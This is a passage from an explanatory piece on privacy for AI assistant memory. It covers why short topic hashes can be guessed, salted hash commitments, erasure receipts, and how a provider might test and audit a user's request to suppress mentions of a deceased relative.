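A plain hash of a short topic gives the topic away, even when the hash function works properly, because there are so few likely inputs to try. Suppose her husband finds the receipt and wants to know its topic. He can hash "divorce", "miscarriage", "Tom" and every other likely word, and look for a match. An ordinary laptop can compute millions of hashes per second, so a list of 100,000 names and topics would take less than a second.

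The remedy is to add a long random number to the text before hashing it. This is called a hash commitment. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, far too many to try for each topic. But she needs the number to check the hash, and anyone who finds it together with the receipt can start guessing topics again, so her device should store the two separately.

A receipt for full erasure needs only a list of stores and dates. It shouldn't include a hash of the topic, even one made with a random number, because the hash would let someone confirm a guess about what the user had erased. It would also leave a trace of the topic in the file meant to prove that it was gone.

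### A workable combination for Tom

Tom's sister can tell from a single unwanted mention that the boundary has failed, but she can't establish from her own experience, in any reasonable time, that failures are rare. Only the provider can tell her which stores it searched and which filters ran, and she needs an auditor if she doesn't want to take its word for that.

If she chooses suppression, the provider could start with a neutral label and a covered entry. It would ask her once for permission to test the boundary on temporary copies of her account, then run 300 relevant conversations with the rule and 300 without it. If the tests found a problem, the provider would fix the rule and repeat them. The settings page would show "Tested this month" and link to the figures.

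The provider would repeat the tests after any major change to the model or filter, and after she discussed Tom herself. It wouldn't notify her each time, since a message about "your topic setting" in June could be as painful as the birthday reminder. There would be no running count, and the log would stay out of the chat. Once a year, an auditor would test the same controls on invented accounts and inspect how the provider stores the records.

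A friend could check the wording of the entry at the start. After that, she would need to act only if Tom came up. A button marked "This shouldn't have come up" could hide the reply at once and report the failure without her having to type anything. The provider could then trace the source and add that kind of question to its tests.

If she later chose erasure, the provider would delete the suppression record along with everything else and give her a signed receipt that didn't name Tom. There would be no boundary left to test, so her best evidence that the content was gone would be the auditor's report on the deletion method.

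She can't get this whole arrangement from the settings described earlier. For now, she could try the teapot test, ask a friend to look through the calendar and the memory list, and disconnect the mailbox if her aunt's emails are the main risk.
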